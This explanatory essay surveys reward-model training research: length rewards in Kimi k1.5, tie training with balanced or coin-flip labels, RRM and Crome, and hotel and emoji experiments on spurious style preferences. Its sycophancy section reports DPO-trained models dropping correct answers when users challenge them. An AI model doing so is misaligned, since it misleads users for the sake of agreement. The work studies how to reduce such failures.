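A short answer can be correct and still leave out what the user needs, so developers have good reasons to reward more than correctness. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) used two rewards to train the language model Qwen2.5-32B to answer questions from supporting documents. One reward model judged whether each sentence was correct. A second compared the whole answer with an "anchor" answer to the same question, giving a positive reward if it preferred the new answer and a negative one otherwise.

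The anchors were answers in which the first model had found no errors, so whenever the new answer also had none, the second model was comparing two equally correct answers. Ma and colleagues multiplied its verdict by a weight, added the result to the correctness score and trained with GRPO. If each answer had a single reward and the second model favoured two of four correct answers, those two would have advantages of 1 and the other two would have advantages of −1, whatever the weight. The actual system rewarded each sentence separately, so its advantages would differ.

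GPT-4.1 judged answers to 94 difficult questions from Tencent's search engine and 100 questions from CRUD, a Chinese question-answering dataset. It counted the error-free answers and compared each new answer with the original model's answer for usefulness.

| Reward used in training | Tencent, fully correct | Tencent, wins–losses | CRUD, fully correct | CRUD, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48 | – | 66 | – |
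| Preference only | 53 | 34–28 | 76 | 76–6 |
| Correctness only | 50 | 33–27 | 84 | 79–7 |
| Both | 59 | 43–20 | 86 | 85–3 |

The combined reward produced the largest number of fully correct answers on both sets, so adding preferences did not reduce correctness here, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. On the Tencent questions, the preference reward alone slightly lowered the share of correct sentences, from 88.8% to 86.7%. The wins in usefulness may also partly reflect style, because GPT-4.1 could have favored the same presentation as the preference model.

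### Rewarding the shortest correct answer

Sometimes a developer wants to change the style. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering, which costs time and money, so a shorter correct solution is more useful if nothing else is lost. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on one of its reasoning models, describes a reward for this purpose. It compares the lengths of several solutions to the same problem and calculates

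λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct solution receives λ. A wrong solution receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so it never earns a bonus for being short. For correct solutions of 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens, λ is 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. The developers multiply the result by a weight and add it to the reward for correctness. If that reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the longest correct solution scores higher than every wrong one as long as the weight is below 2.

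Like GRPO, this formula can magnify small differences. Two correct solutions of 500 and 510 tokens receive 0.5 and −0.5, the same as solutions of 500 and 5,000. But Kimi's training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a smaller weight on the length reward does weaken the push towards shorter answers. The developers introduced the length reward gradually because it could slow learning early in training.

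They tried the same idea with DPO. The shortest correct solution became the chosen response, and the rejected responses were longer solutions that were either wrong or correct but at least 1.5 times as long. Many pairs therefore contained two correct answers, deliberately labeled by length. Because the shorter response wins every pair, the data put no upper limit on the fitted style weight. The data also contain no example of a long correct solution beating a short wrong one. The length reward used in reinforcement learning covers that case because it accounts for correctness separately.

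Shortening the responses reduced accuracy on hard problems. A short version of the model, trained for an extra phase with the length penalty, solved 60.8% of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination using an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full-length version solved 77.5%.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

Training on preference pairs can also change behaviour that the pairs don't seem to be about. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers asked a model factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with replies such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model then changed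 to wrong ones.

For OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training data, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. The dataset had 260,000 pairs:

- **Strong against weak.** In 125,000 pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.
- **Judged by GPT.** In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected the winning and losing responses from a pool of 23 models.
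- **Longer conversations.** The other 10,000 contained more than one turn.

These pairs did not explicitly teach the model to give in to the user. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those, both responses complied with the request and differed only in quality. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stated view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time.

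Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6% of the time. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of more than 35%, while training on the same pairs with their labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%. The swap also damaged the model more generally, cutting its accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 56% to 39%. But across 15 combinations of chosen and rejected models, the trained model tended to be more sycophantic when the ratio between their sycophancy rates was larger.

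No small group of pairs was responsible. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour did not reduce it, and training on 75,000 random strong-against-weak pairs reproduced it. Training on the chosen responses without the rejected ones had less than half the effect.

The answers in many of these pairs must have differed in correctness and completeness, because Qwen3-32B is far more accurate than Qwen3-0.6B (79% against 42% on the knowledge test). The experiment shows that DPO can pass on a difference between two models that no single pair reveals, but it does not show that this happens when both answers are correct. Repeating the experiment with only the pairs in which both models answered correctly would test this.

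*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found a similar effect in deliberately selected pairs. The researchers measured how an instruction to be sycophantic changed a model's probability of giving each response in 740,000 pairs, then kept 25,000 pairs in which the change favoured the chosen response. The selected pairs looked unrelated to sycophancy, but DPO on them increased sycophancy more than training on a random selection did.

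Not all preference data have this effect. Tülu 3's developers drew responses from many models, and DPO on this data slightly lowered the model's sycophancy rate, from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced these responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. In the preference datasets that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined, including Arena votes, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

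## Using balanced ties to remove a style preference

When annotators pick the long pencil solution over the terse one, training on their choice raises the style weight. If a developer instead enters the same pair twice, once with each solution as the winner, training shrinks that weight. Both cases use the same texts with different labels.

Entering a pair twice, once with each solution marked as preferred, has the same effect as the half-and-half loss for ties. If the reward is currently higher for one style, the entry that marks the other style as preferred has the larger gradient, so the style weight moves towards zero and stops there. Neither entry changes the correctness weight, because both solutions are correct.

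A developer could also reduce a style preference by training on pairs in which the better answer has less of the style. But those pairs keep pushing the style's weight down after it reaches zero, so the reward model can end up penalizing the style. Several reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized long answers. Balanced pairs would shrink the weight toward zero whether it was positive or negative.

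A constructed example shows how many balanced pairs it takes. The ordinary data are as before: the more styled response wins 80% of equally correct pairs, and the correct response wins 95% of one-correct pairs with matching styles. Training on these data alone gives a style weight of 1.39, and a wrong answer draws level with a style lead of 2.1 units. The developer then adds balanced pairs whose responses differ by either one or four units of style:

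| Balanced share of equally correct pairs | Style weight, one unit apart | Lead needed | Style weight, four units apart | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.21 | 2.4 | 0.52 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 3.3 | 0.16 | 19 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 4.8 | 0.07 | 41 |

Tied pairs with a large contrast in style reduce the style weight far more than pairs with a small one, because the contrast both widens the reward gap between the two responses and multiplies the effect of that gap on the weight. The annotators' choices based on taste remain in the data and keep pushing the weight away from zero, so it never quite gets there.

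### Answers to the wrong question

Balanced training needs many pairs of equal value, which are expensive to find among good answers. It is easier to find responses that are equally useless. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"), build such pairs from an ordinary preference dataset:

1. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four that belong to other prompts.
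2. If a pair contains one response to the prompt and one to another prompt, the response to the prompt wins.
3. If both responses belong to other prompts, the pair is a tie.

Six responses make 15 pairs. One is the original comparison, eight set a relevant response against an irrelevant one, and six are ties.

Suppose the two pencil solutions appear under the question "What is the capital of Italy?" Neither answers it, so a reward model that scores the formatted solution higher has to reduce the gap. Ordinary data contain no pairs like this, because both responses are always on topic. Liu, Xiong and colleagues point out that if 80% of the winners are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, without using the prompt.

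They tested the method on a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B that reads both responses and predicts the winner. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They also used DPO to train one language model with the plain reward model and another with the robust one. Using the robust model raised the MT-Bench score from 7.27 to 8.31 and the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. These gains come from the ties combined with the pairs that a relevant response wins. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also describes adding comparisons with responses from other prompts as effective.

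Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine neutral pairs with pairs that differ in one aspect of quality. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The better version wins.
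3. The researchers attach both these new pairs and the original pairs to an unrelated question, and train on them with the half-and-half loss.
4. They keep only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The third step corrects a side effect of the second. If a rewrite makes an answer both clearer and longer, training on the pair teaches the reward model to favour length as well as clarity. When the same pair is placed under an unrelated question, clarity has no value, and labelling the pair a tie trains the model not to value the extra length either.

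Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with their own version of RRM. With Gemma 2 9B, average accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Type of reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both responses together | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Bradley–Terry, one score per response | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome also had the higher average with two other base models. Its largest gains were in safety and reasoning. In the difficult chat category it beat RRM in only three of the six comparisons.

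They also tested the neutral pairs' contribution separately. Every version trained with neutral pairs did better than one trained only on the changes in quality, on RewardBench and on reWordBench, a test that alters responses without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them. This is fairly direct evidence that the neutral pairs reduce sensitivity to surface features.

Training on ties between irrelevant answers may not remove the style preference between correct ones. The two-part reward applies the same style weight to every answer, so a tie between two irrelevant answers lowers it for correct answers too. But a neural network could learn to favour headings only when an answer is on topic, which would fit both the ties and the annotators' choices. The benchmark gains suggest that real networks don't completely separate on-topic from off-topic answers, but neither method's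 results include the reward gap between two correct answers that differ in style.

### Equal answers with random labels

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which pairs responses of equal quality to the same prompt. Each pair is added to the training set like any other, with the winner chosen by coin flip. The loss stays the same, so a developer only has to change the data.

Theorem 6.2 bounds the typical size of the reward gaps due to spurious features when a share α of the pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties. Measured on the mixed data, this size is no larger than what ordinary training produces on ordinary data, and it is strictly smaller if the ties differ in the features that the model would otherwise rely on.

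The proof needs several assumptions beyond those behind the earlier theorem on how spurious weights arise, such as small reward gaps. The two responses in a tie must have identical causal features. Adding ties must not strengthen the combined effect of mean bias and correlation leakage that drives the spurious weights. This condition always holds when style and quality differences are uncorrelated, but otherwise it is an assumption about the data.

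In a simple case, the theorem gives a number. If all spurious features vary independently and by the same amount, then

spurious weight with ties / spurious weight without ties ≤ αV / (αV + (1 − α)T)

Here V is the average squared difference in a spurious feature in ordinary pairs, and T is the same average in ties. With 30% ties, the limit is 0.70 if T = V and 0.32 if T = 5V. For the constructed example with 30% ties, the formula gives a limit of 0.70 when the two answers in each balanced pair are one unit apart, and the exact ratio is 0.65. When they are four units apart, the limit is 0.13 and the exact ratio is 0.11.

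The theorem also covers changes in the relation between style and quality after training. With a single spurious feature, ties cannot increase the resulting error, to a first approximation. With several, the proof only bounds the error by the worst case for ordinary training, so a particular change could still cause more error with ties than without them.

Ties can change the correctness weights indirectly. When style and correctness are correlated in ordinary data, the model gives one part of the credit for the other, and shrinking the style weights lets the correctness weights readjust. In a simulation with linear models, Moya and colleagues compared the causal weights with those of a model trained without the spurious features. At the highest share of ties, the distance between the two sets of weights was about a fifth of its original size.

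Ties had a similar benefit for neural networks. In the simulation where accuracy on the adversarial test had stayed near 25% no matter how many ordinary pairs the researchers added, making 25% of the pairs ties raised it to about 70%, but only with larger training sets. The accuracy gap between pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality and pairs where they disagreed fell from about 70 to 45 percentage points.

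### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues also tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. Each prompt described two hotels and asked which was better for the user. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. Seven other details did not affect it, including street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees. In training, better hotels almost always had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff.

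The researchers trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, then repeated the training with ties making up 30% of the data. The hotels in each tie were nearly equal in quality. In high-contrast ties, one hotel had the most attractive value for every irrelevant detail and the other had the least attractive, with a random choice of which was which. In low-contrast ties, the irrelevant details followed quality as usual, so two nearly equal hotels also looked alike. The table shows how often each model chose the better hotel:

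| Training data | Details match quality, as in training | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Low-contrast ties added | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| High-contrast ties added | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so the ten-point difference in the last column comes from the contrast, not from extra data. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11.4 points when even 10% of the data were ties, and by 22.3 points when half were.

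In the experiment, the ordinary labels depended only on quality, so the model picked up the irrelevant details through their correlation with quality. But when annotators choose between two correct answers by style, they create a direct preference for that style. Ties should still help, though as in the constructed example, they would have to outweigh labels that consistently reward the style.

### Choosing the ties with the largest reward gaps

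A tie teaches nothing if the model already gives both responses the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore look for the ties that a model gets most wrong:

1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Take winning responses from those pairs and change only a known spurious feature, which gives a pool of ties.
3. Measure the reward gap that the trained model assigns to each tie.
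4. Keep the ties with the largest gaps, whichever response the model favours.
5. Label each one by a coin flip, then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

Measuring the gaps requires only running the model. If the style differences among the ties follow a normal distribution shaped like the one in the ordinary data, the expected benefit of a tie with gap g is proportional to g · tanh(g/2). A tie with a gap of 4 then has about eight times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 1. This calculation treats each tie as a small addition to the data. In practice, ties with similar contrasts overlap, so their benefits don't simply add up.

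The researchers tested the method on two tasks with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties for each. One was a new version of the hotel task, in which the responses were hotel profiles and the two profiles in a tie differed only in the seven irrelevant details. The other used real responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels. The safe response was always the preferred one, and the researchers inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each response, usually more into the safe one. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no emojis.

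The table shows accuracy when the spurious pattern was reversed:

| Ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

A model that had learned a bias against emojis would also do well on the reversed test. The researchers therefore included a test in which the number of emojis was unrelated to safety. Accuracy was 81.3% with the 500 selected ties, 77.5% with random ties and 71.1% with no ties, so a new bias against emojis does not explain the gain.

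Adding all the emoji ties reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on test pairs with the same pattern as the training data, where the shortcut still worked. There was no such loss on hotels. Selection also did better in a single run on each task with a larger model, Qwen3-4B. With 500 ties, it scored 62.6% against 27.2% on hotels and 71.1% against 63.4% on emojis.

Adding ties reduced the style preference when Moya, Matlia and colleagues trained a new model from the original starting point, but not when they continued training the model that had already learned the shortcut. On hotels, the average squared reward gap between tied responses was 27.4 before they added ties. It fell to 0.5 when they trained a new model with the whole pool, but rose to 32.8 when they continued training the old one. The pattern was the same for emojis. Continued training still improved the old model's accuracy, so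 a developer who adds ties to a finished model and checks only its accuracy could wrongly conclude that the style preference has gone.

### Who knows that two answers are equal?

The most serious practical objection to balanced ties is that someone has to know which responses are equally good. A program that checks only final answers cannot establish this. If one of two solutions reaches the correct answer through errors that cancel out, labelling the pair twice, with each solution preferred once, trains the reward model to ignore whether the reasoning is sound.

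The two responses may not need to match exactly in quality. In a simulation with linear models, Moya and colleagues used ties whose responses differed slightly in quality and much more in spurious features, and the spurious weights still shrank roughly as predicted. The hotels in their language-model experiment were also only nearly equal. Moya and colleagues do not establish how large a difference in quality the method can tolerate.

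A developer can also create two equally good answers by changing only the style of an existing one. Removing the emojis from a response leaves every sentence intact, and a program could do the same with bold type or headings. Paraphrasing is riskier. Srivastava and colleagues tried having a language model paraphrase answers while preserving their content, but warn that this can accidentally change the substance and that the resulting variations in style may not resemble those in real responses. This is one reason they prefer pairing answers with an unrelated question, so that no one has to judge whether two good answers are equal. But Moya, Matlia and colleagues explain that the theory of tie training does not cover unrelated questions, because two responses to other prompts usually differ in content as well as style.

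Selecting ties by their reward gap makes mislabeled ties more harmful. In the hotel and emoji tasks, the responses were equal by construction, so a large gap could only be a model error. Among ties declared by people, a large gap might instead mean that the model correctly penalized a mistake the annotator missed. A developer who picked the largest gaps would then collect the worst labels along with the most useful ones. Rechecking the selected pairs would help, and there would be far fewer of them than in the whole pool.

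The researchers who developed tie training warn that re-examining near-equal pairs to find the slightly better response, rather than labeling them by coin flip, can backfire. A judge who can barely see a difference in quality is easily swayed by presentation. If close inspection picks the more styled response in 60% of such pairs, and the responses differ by one unit of style, a model trained on those pairs alone would learn a style weight of 0.41. With coin flips, it would learn a weight of zero. Even when close inspection finds the better response, the gain is small, because a very small difference in quality provides little information about quality in general.

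Balanced labels can't correct a bias in how reviewers judge equality. If a careful reviewer consistently rates a confident explanation as equal to a better but more hesitant one, the resulting ties train the reward model to treat confidence as making up for the difference in quality. More careful reviewing can remove the preferences of hasty reviewers, except those that careful reviewers share.

### Evidence from small, artificial tasks

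The clearest results come from models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and from spurious features the researchers planted. Moya and colleagues defend this design because it lets them vary style and quality separately, which natural data rarely allow. They name natural preference data as the next step. RRM and Crome use larger models, and Crome at least was trained on an ordinary preference dataset, but their main results are overall accuracies, which can rise for reasons unrelated to style.

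Real style preferences also involve many features at once, and nobody has a complete list of them. Moya and colleagues suggest different ties depending on what a developer knows. If the feature is known, a program can change it directly. If the developer suspects several features, such as length and formatting, they can vary each one while preserving the content. If the feature is unknown, they can use pairs from other prompts, which vary many features at once. Pairs that annotators have already marked as ties could serve a similar purpose, and developers who discard them would only need to keep them. In Chen and colleagues' translation experiment, DPO on clear pairs alone produced large reward gaps between translations of nearly equal measured quality, which suggests that tied pairs have reward gaps to correct.

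A more direct test could use expert-approved mathematical solutions with and without formatting, like those in the judge experiment proposed earlier. Researchers would train one reward model on these pairs labelled by annotators' taste and another on the same pairs labelled both ways. They could then compare the models' score gaps on new pairs of correct solutions, and check whether each model still ranks a plain correct solution above a formatted wrong one.

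### When the favoured style helps readers

Balanced labels remove the preference for any difference between the two responses, including useful ones. If a developer labels every pair of correct solutions a tie, those labels no longer train the reward to favour worked steps that help a learner or a proof that is quicker to check. The two-part reward uses one number for all differences in style, so it stops rewarding helpful headings as well as decorative ones.

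The remedy is to balance only differences that a developer has reason to think worthless. Emojis, bold type on unimportant words and repeated statements of the final answer are good candidates. Explanations qualify only if tests with readers show that they add nothing. Pairs that differ in other ways can keep their ordinary labels, so that a response still wins when its presentation makes it easier to understand.

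The choice may also need to depend on the prompt. Differences in headings could count as a tie in answers of one or two sentences but keep their ordinary labels in long explanations, where headings help. A flexible reward model could learn this distinction, but only if the balanced pairs cover short answers and the ordinary pairs cover long ones. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how many ties to add. With too many, the reward model could lose a modest preference that readers want.
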